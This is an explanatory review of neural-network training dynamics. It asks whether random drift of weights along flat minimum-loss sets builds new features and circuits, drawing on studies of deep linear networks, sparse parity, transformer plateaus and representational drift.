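# Whether random drift along flat minima builds new structure in neural networks

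## What is meant by flat minima, drift and new structure?

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. In most modern networks, many weight settings match the examples equally well. Because training has a random element, it can keep moving the weights from one such setting to another after the match has stopped improving. Researchers disagree about how much this late movement matters. It may only change the weights' values, or it may help form the internal parts the network works with, called features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as an edge in an image or the language of a text. A circuit is a set of connected weights that carry out an identifiable computation.

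### Training with noise

The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network fits its examples, often the average squared difference between output and target. The gradient lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and gradient descent takes repeated small steps in the downhill direction. Computing the gradient on all the data at every step costs too much, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD): at each step the algorithm draws a small random batch of examples, a minibatch, and uses the gradient on that batch alone. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, write a step of this kind in a form that reduces, for plain SGD, to

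θ_new = θ − η(∇L(θ) + ξ).

Here θ is all the weights, η is the learning rate (the step size), ∇L is the gradient on all the data, and ξ is the gradient noise, the random difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient. The noise averages to zero. Its variance is the variance of the single-example gradients divided by the batch size B, so the ratio η/B determines how noisy training is overall.

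Gradient noise can also vanish. With squared loss, a network that fits every example exactly has a zero gradient on each one, so every minibatch gradient is zero too. Theorists who want to study noise at a minimum therefore often add label noise, fresh random errors in the training targets at each step.

### Why there are many equally good settings

An overparameterised network has more weights than examples to fit. The online essay *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* illustrates the consequence with a network that has n weights and a single output. The weight settings that produce one particular output on the first example form a surface with n − 1 dimensions. Each further example cuts that surface down by one more dimension, so after k examples at least n − k dimensions usually remain. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved that with n weights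 and d data points, where n > d, the lowest points of the loss usually form a set of dimension n − d. For a two-layer network wider than its task requires, *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) adds that this set is connected, so the weights could in principle move between any two solutions without raising the loss. The usual names for such a connected set are the zero-loss manifold or the minimiser manifold; "minimum-loss set" is plainer and also covers cases where the lowest loss is above zero.

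Two weights are enough for a picture. Let the network multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, and let the target be x itself. Up to a constant factor the loss is

L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. That equation describes a hyperbola, and it is enough to look at the branch where both weights are positive. The points (1, 1), (2, ½) and (10, 1/10) all lie on it, and all of them compute exactly the same function for every possible input. Large networks contain the same redundancy. In an attention head, a component of the transformer networks behind language models, two matrices influence the output only through their product, as Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out.

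### Curvature is not slope

The Hessian is the table of all second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along the table's principal directions. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) gives the eigenvalues on the hyperbola as w₁² + w₂² across the curve and 0 along it. The first is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 1/10), so the loss curves about fifty times more sharply across the hyperbola at the second point, even though the network computes the same function everywhere on the hyperbola.

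The word "flat" therefore has two uses. A flat direction is one along which the loss has almost no curvature, and every point of the hyperbola has one. A flat minimum is one around which the loss rises gently, and the flattest on this branch is the balanced point (1, 1), where the two weights are equal.

A further confusion does more damage. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) describes flat directions as those in which the loss changes "by very little or not at all", and takes small Hessian eigenvalues as an indication of them. But consider an example from Lu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape*:

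L = γx₁²/2 − x₂.

The second derivative with respect to x₂ is zero, so the direction has no curvature, but its slope is −1 everywhere and the loss keeps falling as x₂ grows. Zero curvature doesn't guarantee a constant loss at a true minimum either. A loss that rises as the fourth power of a weight has zero curvature at its lowest point, as Bushnaq and colleagues' discussion of quartic directions implies, but moving the weight away from that point still raises the loss. We therefore can't tell whether the loss was changing just from knowing that the weights moved along a flat direction.

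### Four motions that look like drift

A toy loss from *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) helps to sort the possible causes of movement:

ℓ(x, y) = c(y) + ½a(y)x².

The variable y runs along the floor of a valley and x runs across it. The function c gives the height of the floor, and a gives the steepness of the walls. The slope in the y direction is c′(y) + ½a′(y)x².

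If the floor is level and the walls are equally steep everywhere, both terms vanish and only noise can move y. If the noise is also the same everywhere, y undergoes undirected drift, which is a random walk along the flat directions. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

The valley can also widen in one direction while its floor stays level. Noise keeps knocking x off centre, and since x² is positive on either side, the term ½a′(y)x² does not average to zero, so y moves slowly towards the wider part. This systematic motion along the minimum-loss set is called the noise-driven push. It arises because gradient noise varies from place to place or interacts with curvature, and it occurs even though the gradient vanishes on the set and the noise has zero mean. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain it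 by a separation of speeds, in which fast random motion across the valley causes slow, steady motion along it. The slow motion covers a distance of order η² per step, so the weights need on the order of 1/η² steps to move appreciably.

Weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, can move a network along the zero-loss set without noise. According to *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), a network that has memorised its data under weight decay moves in whichever direction shrinks its weights fastest while staying on that set. (Grokking is a jump in performance on unseen examples long after the network has fitted its training data.) On the hyperbola, the sum w₁² + w₂² is smallest at (1, 1), which is also the flattest point.

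The remaining case is slow descent, where the floor tilts so that c(y) falls as y moves. This is ordinary gradient descent on a shallow slope. Lu and colleagues describe language-model pretraining as movement through a steep valley with a "river" at the bottom, where long-run progress is mostly along the river. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports an experiment in which directions that look flat accounted for the fall in loss. After a period of normal SGD, the experimenters restricted the updates to the most sharply curved directions, and the training loss stopped falling. When they kept only the remaining directions, the loss fell as it does in normal training. The 2018 paper had found that the gradient was concentrated in the sharp directions. The two results are compatible if the weights mostly bounce between the valley's steep walls while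 moving slowly along the river.

Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, separated several of these motions in the two-weight model. They used targets with random errors, so that gradient noise remained at the minimum, and tracked the quantity D = w₁² − w₂², which fixes the position along the curve and equals zero at the balanced point. Under noise-free descent with very small steps, D never changes, so the starting point determines where training ends, as *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) also derives. From (2, 0.1), where D is 3.99, the weights can only end near (2.06, 0.49). When Ziyin and colleagues injected artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, D wandered without limit. Under real minibatch noise, D shrank to zero. In their small-step approximation, the random part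 of the change in D cancels exactly, so minibatch noise pushes the weights toward the balanced point without causing undirected drift along this curve.

Weight decay speeds up the same shrinkage, and in their formula its strength is added to the rate that the noise produces. Either noise or weight decay could therefore have brought a network to the balanced point, and an experimenter has to switch off one of them to find out which did. Even that may not be enough, because *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* reports that gradient descent without noise also balances the weights if the steps are large enough to make it oscillate across the valley.

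### Three grades of structural change

"The structure changed" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one of them does not carry over to the next.

The mildest is reorganisation, in which the network computes the same function with its parts arranged differently. A move from (2, ½) to (1, 1) is an example. Showing reorganisation requires evidence that the weights or internal activations change while the outputs stay the same. Equal loss does not establish that the outputs are the same, since two networks can make different mistakes and have the same average loss. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a stricter test, the behavioural loss, which is the average squared distance between the outputs of two weight settings on the same inputs. They define it on the training data, so a claim about the whole function would require testing other inputs too.

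Simplification goes further, leaving the network with fewer parts or with weight matrices of lower rank (matrices that act on fewer independent directions). Its signs are units that stop activating, a drop in rank, or parts that an investigator can delete without effect. In *A strong implicit bias in SGD dynamics towards much simpler subnetworks*, Ganguli claims that SGD simplifies expressive networks by driving them into regions of weight space that it cannot leave, where they have far fewer independent weights. Moving to a wider valley does not by itself simplify a network. Bushnaq and colleagues count a network's effective parameters, in the simplest case, as the number of weights minus the number of free directions. By that count, the two-weight network has one effective parameter at every point of the hyperbola, from the sharp end to the flat one.

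The strongest grade of new structure is a computation that the network did not perform before. Showing this requires finding a circuit in the later network whose removal destroys some ability, and showing that the earlier network had neither that circuit nor an equivalent. Attributing the circuit to drift also requires showing that the loss was not falling and that weight decay was not acting on the weights.

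The definition of a minimum-loss set allows this, because the weight settings in it need to agree only on the training data. Suppose the two-weight network has a second input z and a third weight, so that it computes w₁w₂x + w₃z, and z is zero in every training example. Then w₃ can take any value without changing the training loss, and as it drifts, the network's response to inputs with nonzero z changes. The result is a new function, though hardly an organised one. A circuit needs many weights to take matching values together, and opinions differ on whether drift can bring this about.

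### The dispute

One view is that circuits form because each stage of their construction lowers the loss, so motion that leaves the loss unchanged cannot assemble them. The 2024 forum essay *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* states that "nothing interesting ever happens during a random walk on a loss min surface". It compares two craters whose bottoms look identical, one with a valley leading down into it and the other isolated. Descent reaches the first crater from a vastly larger area, because a network can fix one weight, lower the loss, and then fix the next. To reach the isolated crater, it would have to get several things right at once. The essay's author is typically about 95 per cent confident in such claims, but cautions that talk of "structures" may soon give way to a better description.

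Other work on this side addresses the mechanism. Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues, in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, propose that circuits in language models emerge from gradients that many examples share. *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* stresses that SGD follows the immediate gradient, and contrasts this with the popular idea that training favors simple solutions because they occupy more of weight space.

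The opposing view starts from the fact that many solutions share the minimum loss. If the gradient is zero all along this set of solutions, something else must determine where on it a network ends up, and that position can affect what the network has learned. Li and colleagues prove this for one simple case, a linear model with d inputs of which only κ matter. SGD with label noise finds the right solution from a number of examples proportional to κ ln d, while noise-free descent from certain starting points needs a number proportional to d. In a more realistic setting, Zhou and colleagues trained language models of 93 and 170 million parameters and found that small, noisy batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. But deeper basins have lower loss, so the solutions compared were not equally good, and the width of a basin cannot be used to identify the circuits in it. A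 stronger version of the view holds that even undirected drift would favour simple networks, because they have more directions in which the parameters can change without raising the loss, and so take up more of the minimum-loss set.

Part of the disagreement is about words. The 2024 essay, which holds that "everything is a loss phenomenon", allows for other influences as long as they trace back to the loss, and the noise-driven push depends on how the loss curves. Someone can also think that noise selects among solutions without claiming that it builds any of them. The factual disagreement is over whether motion at constant loss ever produces a new computation. This is hard to test in large language models because, as the essay notes, their training stops well short of a minimum. Most of their pretraining is also online, meaning that the network sees each example once, so there is no fixed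 set of examples for it to finish fitting. Slow descent therefore remains a possible cause of almost any late change.

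## How does the loss gradient build features and circuits?

Training often goes through a long plateau in which the loss stays almost level, then falls steeply, and afterwards the network can do something it could not do before. If circuits form because each stage of building them lowers the loss, the plateau needs an explanation other than a random search in which the weights wander until they come across a working circuit. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) gives one for a network simple enough to solve on paper.

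### Growth from a small start

Their network passes an input x through a hidden layer to the output with no nonlinear step, so it computes W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same functions. But according to *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), a hidden layer dramatically changes the course of learning even when it adds nothing to what the network can represent. Theorists therefore use these "deep linear networks" to study how depth affects learning.

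The network has to learn a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits this table into independent patterns called modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and a number σ gives the strength of that link in the data. In a data set of living things and their properties, the strongest mode might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one birds from fish.

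Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the modes start out separate inside the hidden layer. Two numbers then describe the network's grasp of a mode: a, the weight from the input pattern into the hidden layer, and b, the weight from there to the output pattern. They change according to

τ da/dt = b(σ − ab) and τ db/dt = a(σ − ab),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. This is gradient descent on a loss proportional to (σ − ab)². With σ = 1 it is the two-weight network of the previous section, and the minimum-loss set is the same hyperbola. Here, though, training starts near the origin, with both weights close to zero, and the hyperbola is where it ends.

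Let s = ab be the strength that the mode has reached so far. If the two weights start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into one:

τ ds/dt = 2s(σ − s).

The factor σ − s is the remaining error. The factor s appears because each weight's gradient contains the other weight, so strengthening the connection into the hidden layer helps only to the extent that a connection out of it already exists. A mode therefore grows slowly while it is weak, speeds up as it gets stronger, and slows again as the error approaches zero.

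The time to reach half strength from a starting value s₀ is (τ/2σ) ln((σ − s₀)/s₀). Starting from s₀ = 0.001, a mode with σ = 1 reaches half strength at about 3.5τ and a mode with σ = 0.5 at about 6.2τ. Much of this growth is hard to see in the loss curve. By 2τ, more than halfway to its half-strength point, the stronger mode has grown about fiftyfold, from 0.001 to 0.052, but its squared error has fallen by only a tenth. By 5τ the error is almost gone. The loss decreases throughout, and the equation has no random term.

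The plateau also lengthens only logarithmically as the starting value s₀ shrinks, which would not be true of a search. Starting the stronger mode a thousand times smaller, at one millionth, only doubles the wait, to 6.9τ.

To check the formula, Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network on 32 input patterns whose output features followed a branching tree. The modes rose roughly along the predicted curves, even though the small random starting weights did not satisfy the formula's assumptions. A network with a nonlinear hidden layer behaved similarly on this task, but they warned that the similarity probably depends on the problem. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), deep linear networks also reproduce in outline how children's concepts develop, including the way broad categories split into finer ones.

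### From one saddle to the next

The gradient is zero at the origin, where a = b = 0, so noise-free descent starting there would never move. Random starting weights prevent this. Chance therefore contributes to the growth of a mode through the starting weights, before the first training step.

The origin is a saddle point because the loss falls as the weights move away from it along the diagonal a = b and rises as they move away along a = −b. Unlike a minimum-loss set, a saddle has a direction that leads down, and the slope along it steepens as the weights move away. A flat stretch in a loss curve can occur in either case, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether the weights are near a saddle or on a minimum-loss set.

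When a deep linear network has many modes and starts from very small weights, it passes close to a series of saddles, a process called saddle-to-saddle learning. At each saddle the loss levels off until the next mode has grown large enough to reduce it noticeably, and each escape raises the rank of the network's overall matrix by one. Each new mode counts as a new computation in the sense of the previous section, since the network now uses a correlation that it did not use before.

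Saxe and colleagues' solution leaves out gradient noise. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, put it back. They model SGD as a continuous random process and work out how strongly the noise shakes each mode. For two layers and no label noise, the variance that the noise adds to a mode's strength per unit of time is

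D = 8(η/B) s²(σ − s)²,

where η/B is again the ratio of learning rate to batch size. The product s(σ − s) also appears in the growth equation. The typical size of the random kicks, the square root of D, is therefore proportional to the gradient's own push. Both are tiny while the mode is weak, both peak at half strength, and both vanish when the mode reaches its target. This is bad news for the idea of a search on the plateau, because the noise along a mode is weakest when the mode has hardly begun to grow.

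In deeper networks the peak comes later, at 0.6σ with four layers, but still before the network has fully learned the mode. Measuring the noise along a mode could therefore help someone predict when the network was about to learn it. Corlouer and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, including runs in which the layers were less aligned than the derivation assumes.

They also derive a noise-driven push on the strength of each mode, proportional to η/B. In their experiments, noise changed the pace of learning but not the order in which modes were learned. A six-layer network learned five modes from strongest to weakest under both full gradient descent and SGD, but SGD took longer. Their theory is least reliable at predicting the pace. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while the simulation of their continuous equation needed 30.

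After the network has learned a mode, noise barely changes it. The mode's strength settles at its target without label noise and fluctuates around a value close to the target with it. Corlouer and colleagues also cite a result by Wang and Jacot on linear networks with weight penalties, in which SGD noise could move the network from a higher rank to a lower one but not back. If that holds more widely, noise can remove modes but can't add them.

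These results concern linear networks with idealised inputs, and Corlouer and colleagues leave nonlinear networks to future work. Linear networks are also an easy case for gradient descent, because every mode has its own correlation in the data from the start, so there is always a gradient signal for learning it.

### A problem that gives no partial credit

A harder test would be a problem where a nearly correct solution does no better than guessing. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses one such problem, sparse parity. Each input is a string of n bits, written as +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network must learn from labeled strings which k bits determine the label.

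Suppose the label is the product of bits 4, 17 and 31. Someone who guesses bits 4, 17 and 32 has two of the three right, but the product of those bits agrees with the label exactly half the time. Every wrong guess has this same accuracy, no matter how many of its bits are right. Trying combinations until one works therefore seems to be the only way to find the answer, and Barak and colleagues asked whether SGD "stumbles in the dark" this way.

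The experiments used two-layer networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with oscillating response curves, transformers, and a purpose-built network that multiplies weighted sums together. Most runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks could not memorise them. For strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two, three or four relevant bits, all the main designs solved the problem with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024. The transformers needed batches of at least 16. A design counted as solving the problem if at least a fifth of 25 runs reached full accuracy at the best of four learning rates, which is a modest standard.

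The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a power proportional to k (n^O(k)). That is close to the theoretical minimum for a broad class of algorithms that, like SGD, learn from noisy averages. A blind search through weight settings would take time exponential in n, however few bits mattered. But trying subsets of k bits would also take about n^k attempts, so the scaling alone does not rule out that kind of search.

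The distribution of finishing times is stronger evidence against random search. When three of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible triples. A program that guessed triples at random would need 19,600 guesses on average, but its most likely finishing time would be the first guess. Out of a million such programs, about 51 would succeed on the first guess and about 10,000 within the first 196. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials of SGD and found some that took far longer than the median, but none that took far less.

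This rules out a search without memory, but not a random search that finds several parts one after another, which would also rarely finish early. Two further results make that version hard to defend. Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights, with different random batches each time. These runs finished at similar times, while runs from different starting weights varied much more. If the networks had found the relevant bits through luck in the sampling, whether all at once or in stages, changing the batches should have made the finishing times vary widely.

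The experiments also varied the width of the network. Beyond a certain width, adding hidden units did not make the network finish sooner, even with three million units. Greater width mainly reduced the number of unusually slow runs. If the units were searching in parallel, adding more of them should have shortened the search.

### Where the signal comes from

The gradient can still point in a useful direction if nearly right guesses score no better than wrong ones, because the gradient on a weight measures a different correlation from the accuracy of a guess. Barak and colleagues work out this correlation for a single unit that adds up all the bits and switches on when the sum is positive.

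For a loss that rewards agreement between output and label, the gradient on the weight of bit i depends on the average of the label times bit i over the inputs that switch the unit on. Because any bit multiplied by itself gives 1, multiplying the label by a relevant bit cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying by an irrelevant bit leaves a product of k + 1. The unit in effect computes a majority vote. When k is small compared with n, a majority vote correlates more strongly with a product of k − 1 bits than with a product of k + 1, so the gradient is larger on the relevant weights. These correlations are Fourier coefficients, which is why the difference between them is called the "Fourier gap".

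A small example is a single unit trained on the parity of two bits out of five. If every weight starts at 1, the first step of noise-free gradient descent raises the weights of the two relevant bits by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. This first gradient identifies both relevant bits, even though the unit can't compute the parity by itself and its accuracy doesn't reveal which bits are relevant.

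With longer strings, the gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it through the noise takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples. This causes the long plateau. Barak and colleagues describe each weight, approximately, as a biased random walk. After t steps, the bias has moved the weight a distance proportional to t, while noise has moved it a distance proportional to √t. If the noise in a single step is a hundred times larger than the bias, the noise dominates for about the first 10,000 steps, and the bias dominates after that. Over a short stretch of training, this biased walk would be hard to tell from undirected drift.

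The same description suggests a way to measure progress that doesn't show in the loss. Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This quantity rose throughout the plateau, faster than the largest of n unbiased random walks would. They call it a hidden progress measure, and researchers have found others in networks that learn modular addition. Plots of the individual weights explain the delay in the loss, which began to fall visibly only after the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones.

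Flipping labels at random weakens the signal without changing its direction. If 49 per cent of the labels are wrong, their correlation with the true parity falls to one fiftieth of its original value. Networks trained on such labels for the 50-bit problem still found the three bits, though high noise made training take much longer.

Barak and colleagues also removed the noise from training for a version of the purpose-built multiplying network in which each weighted sum covers its own block of the string. Each relevant weight then grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights, much as a and b drive each other's growth in the linear network. With three relevant weights that all start at 1, each equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. Barak and colleagues prove that when the blocks are long, noise-free training spends almost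 all its time with an error above 49 per cent, then rapidly reaches the solution.

The evidence against random search is strong for these problems, but they are small. On longer strings, the exponent in the scaling law gets worse. Barak and colleagues suspect this happens because the weights move before the signal is clear, which changes the gradient they then follow. Their proof for ordinary two-layer networks needs batches of about n^k examples and a special choice of starting weights, so it doesn't cover the small-batch runs that worked in practice. The plateau also doesn't always appear, since very wide networks with polynomial activation functions improved steadily from the beginning when the batches were large.

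For the question of drift, the more important limit is that the experiments don't test networks that have already reached their minimum-loss set, where the full gradient is zero and can't bias the weights toward a circuit. They show that a gradient too weak to see in the loss curve can build a circuit on the parity plateau, where the network performs at chance and its loss is still far above the lowest it could reach.

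### What transformers learn on a plateau

Parity networks are very different from language models, but transformers trained on somewhat richer tasks also go through plateaus. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained BERT, an early language model, to fill in the missing entries of a matrix. At first, the model just copied its input. Then the loss dropped suddenly, its predictions became accurate, and its attention heads, the components that move information between positions, developed patterns that made sense for the task.

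Gopalani and Hu (2025) studied the plateau itself more closely in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*. In their main task, a small transformer receives 16 numbers and must produce 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring numbers, modulo 17. A one-layer model with a single attention head can solve this perfectly. They trained it on fresh data at every step and without weight decay, so neither reused data nor weight decay complicates the results.

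Within about 50 steps, the model had learned to copy the first number. In the remaining output positions it mostly repeated itself, and about 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of those positions had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Neither the repetition nor this collapse existed before training, so the model had lost distinctions it started with. Gopalani and Hu attribute the repetition to a bias of gradient-based training, on the grounds that repetitive sequences are easy to learn. When the task was simply to repeat the first number, the loss showed no noticeable plateau.

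The main task requires each output position to use the right two inputs. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of total attention on the correct positions. It rose from almost zero to about 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved, the share rose noticeably and the repetition and collapse began to decrease.

A quantity that rises before the loss falls might only be a by-product, so they intervened. Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start of training shortened the plateau, and the similarity between representations peaked at about 0.6. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau. When they fixed the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention pattern at their trained values and retrained the remaining layers from scratch, the plateau largely disappeared. Fixing the trained feed-forward layers, or the trained embeddings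 and output layer without the attention, did not remove it, which suggests that the plateau lasted as long as it did mainly because the model had to learn where to attend.

This fits the account of gradual growth, and the absence of weight decay rules out one rival explanation. But Gopalani and Hu did not run a version without gradient noise, so their interventions show which part of the network delayed learning but not what changed that part. They also don't know why attention takes so long to learn in these tasks. One possible reason, based on the growth equation, is that attention multiplies several weight matrices together, and each receives little gradient while the others contribute little. This is a conjecture, because the equation describes a far simpler network.

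The collapse and recovery of representations also occur in real language models. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between representations jumped from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo-2, with 7 billion parameters, it was 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These measurements don't show whether circuits were growing unseen during the collapse, as the correct attention pattern was in the small model.

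### The analogy with precipitation

Some researchers divide the growth of circuits into seeding, amplification and clean-up. During seeding, random weights happen to respond slightly more to some patterns in the data than to others, so the network starts with many weak, redundant detectors. During amplification, the gradient strengthens the detectors that lower the loss most, and the weaker ones stop growing because the error they could have corrected is already gone. During clean-up, weight decay and noise gradually remove the leftover detectors or merge them into stronger circuits.

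One analogy for how circuits form is a solid forming in a liquid. When a chemist mixes solutions of silver nitrate and table salt, silver and chloride ions form tiny clusters, most of which thermal motion breaks up. A cluster that exceeds a critical size survives and grows quickly as more ions attach to it. The solid then slowly rearranges itself into larger, more regular crystals. If the analogy holds, noisy descent on a landscape with many valleys should produce the same three stages of cluster formation, growth and rearrangement. Supporters see a parallel in the common practice of starting training with a low learning rate and raising it gradually, which would give new circuits time to stabilise before the noise increases.

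As a hypothesis about the middle stage, this agrees well with the work above, since a mode in a linear network grows in proportion to its own strength and so pulls ahead of weaker ones. The first stage fits less well. A crystal can't start growing until a random fluctuation carries it over a barrier, but in Saxe and colleagues' equation any strength above zero grows, so there is no critical size. The parity experiments also suggest that seeding doesn't require a random fluctuation during training. If it did, identical starting weights should have led to widely different waiting times, and they did not. The seeds seem to be in the initial weights, although larger networks might still contain barriers that these simple cases lack.

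Noise plays its largest role in the clean-up stage. By then the main circuits exist and the loss can't fall much further, so the gradient no longer keeps the redundant parts in place. By the crystal analogy, random motion should slowly dissolve these parts or absorb them into something more orderly. But a crystal rearranges itself because some arrangements have lower free energy than others, and undirected drift has no equivalent bias toward particular arrangements.

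## What does undirected drift do to a trained network?

A network's weights keep moving after its performance has levelled off. *Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD* (Kunin et al., 2021) found that the distance they travel grows as a power of the number of training steps. The exponent is one half in an ordinary random walk, but it was different in the trained networks. Physicists call such motion anomalous diffusion, and it usually means that the steps are not independent.

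Kunin and colleagues explain the difference by an interaction between the training settings, the gradient noise and the curvature of the loss. Their model treats the weights as a particle with a position and a velocity. They solved it exactly for linear regression, where the weights respond to a modified loss that keeps their velocity low and to currents that make them oscillate. They then trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on the ImageNet photograph collection and found patterns that the model predicts.

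*Machine learning in and out of equilibrium* (Adhikari, Kabakçıoğlu and colleagues, 2023) also studies such currents. One of its measures is the area that a pair of weights sweeps out around the minimum, counting anticlockwise motion as positive and clockwise motion as negative. A random walk with no preferred direction sweeps out zero area on average. Under SGD the average area kept growing with time, so the weights tended to circle in one direction. Circling doesn't bring the weights to new places, but it isn't a random walk, so undirected drift can only be part of how a network moves late in training.

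### Spreading along flat directions

An experimenter can isolate the random part of a trained network's motion by starting many runs from the same network, giving each run different batches, and measuring how far the runs spread apart. Motion that all the runs share, such as descent down a common slope, cancels out of this measurement. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues, 2026) derived a formula for the spread and tested it in this way. Many theories approximate SGD as continuous motion with noise added from outside, but this approximation drops terms that matter at ordinary learning rates, so the paper worked from the separate steps of the algorithm instead. In one of the paper's tests, the continuous approximation underestimated the spread by about 23 per cent.

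The spread in any direction depends on λ, the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a sharp direction the slope pulls the weights back, and the variance among the runs levels off at about cη/2, where η is the learning rate and c is a constant that reflects the strength of the noise. In a nearly flat direction almost nothing pulls them back, and after n steps the variance is roughly

cη²n(λ + ε),

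where ε is a small correction. The variance grows in proportion to n, as it does in an ordinary random walk.

The formula includes the factor λ + ε because gradient noise in a given direction is roughly proportional to the curvature, a pattern Ignashin and colleagues observed in their networks and assumed in the formula. This factor makes drift slow in flat directions, where the weights have the most room to move. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a curvature of about 50, the variance approaches its final level within tens of steps. In a direction where λ + ε is 0.001, it is still only one per cent of that level after 5,000 steps. But a large network has so many flat directions that small spreads can add up to a noticeable distance.

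Ignashin and colleagues saw the growing spread in two small models, an image classifier with 386 weights and a language model trained on a simplified task using Shakespeare's text. In a language model with 6.6 million weights, they could measure only the 20 sharpest directions, where the spread levelled off as predicted. The small-model result needs some care because some of the directions they class as nearly flat had slightly negative curvature. The loss fell on both sides of the starting point, so runs that spread apart along those directions were also moving toward lower loss.

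### When movement between valleys stops

Weights can also move from one valley to another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied this in networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST. At various points in an SGD run, they copied the network and continued training the copy on the full gradient. Without noise, each copy slid to the bottom of its valley, so its endpoint identified the valley. They compared endpoints by which test images each one misclassified, because networks with very different weights can make the same mistakes.

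Copies of the network split off early in training could end in different valleys. Copies split off after a certain point, the freezing time, made largely the same mistakes. In most settings, the network froze by the time it first classified every training image correctly. Yang and colleagues varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each setting. Stronger noise delayed freezing and led to flatter valleys, but test accuracy hardly changed. They attribute freezing to the noise weakening as the landscape flattens, until the weights can no longer cross the barriers between valleys.

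The hopping mostly happens while the network is still learning to fit its data, so it isn't undirected drift along a minimum-loss set. Movement after freezing is a better candidate for such drift. But the networks at the endpoints still make much the same mistakes, which suggests that the later movement did little to change how they classified images.

### What keeps the noise alive

With squared loss, the gradient on each example is proportional to the network's error on it, so gradient noise disappears once the network fits every example exactly. The weights then stop moving, even if there are many equally good solutions nearby, so drift continues only if there is a source of error that training can't remove.

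Label noise is an artificial source, but real data often contain a natural one. The same words can have several continuations, so no single prediction matches every example. A network may also be too small to reproduce everything in its data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the error shrinks as the network grows more confident but never reaches zero.

Weight decay is a less obvious source. Suppose a network is trained to return its input x, which it multiplies by a weight u and then by a weight w. If x² averages 1 and weight decay has strength 0.1, the best compromise is w = u with wu = 0.9, so every output falls 10 per cent short of its target. An example with x = 2 pulls the weights up four times as hard as the decay pulls them down, while one with x = 0.5 pulls only a quarter as hard. The two forces balance on average but almost never on a single example, so the weights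 keep jittering. Without weight decay, this network would fit every example exactly and the weights would stop moving.

### Representations that rotate

*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) uses a larger version of this network to study representational drift, the neuroscience term for slow changes in neural activity while performance stays the same. For example, in the piriform cortex, a brain region that processes smells, the response to an odour changes over days, although the animal still identifies the odour. The model network is linear, has a hidden layer at least as wide as its input, and has to return the input unchanged. Training uses one fresh example at a time, and weight decay supplies the noise.

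The minimum-loss solutions of this network are all rotated copies of one another. If the first layer's weights rotate the hidden representations and the second layer's weights undo the rotation, the output stays the same. Without weight decay, stretching the representations would also leave the loss unchanged, as long as the second layer undid it. Weight decay prevents this because stretching away from the balanced solution makes the weights larger.

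When the weights are near this set, noise pushes them away from it and the slope of the loss brings them back, so their distance from it stays bounded. Nothing brings them back when they move along the set, so they perform a random walk in those directions. The walk is slow because an example has no gradient along the set when the weights are exactly on it. One example first has to push the weights slightly off the set, and then a later example can move them a little along it.

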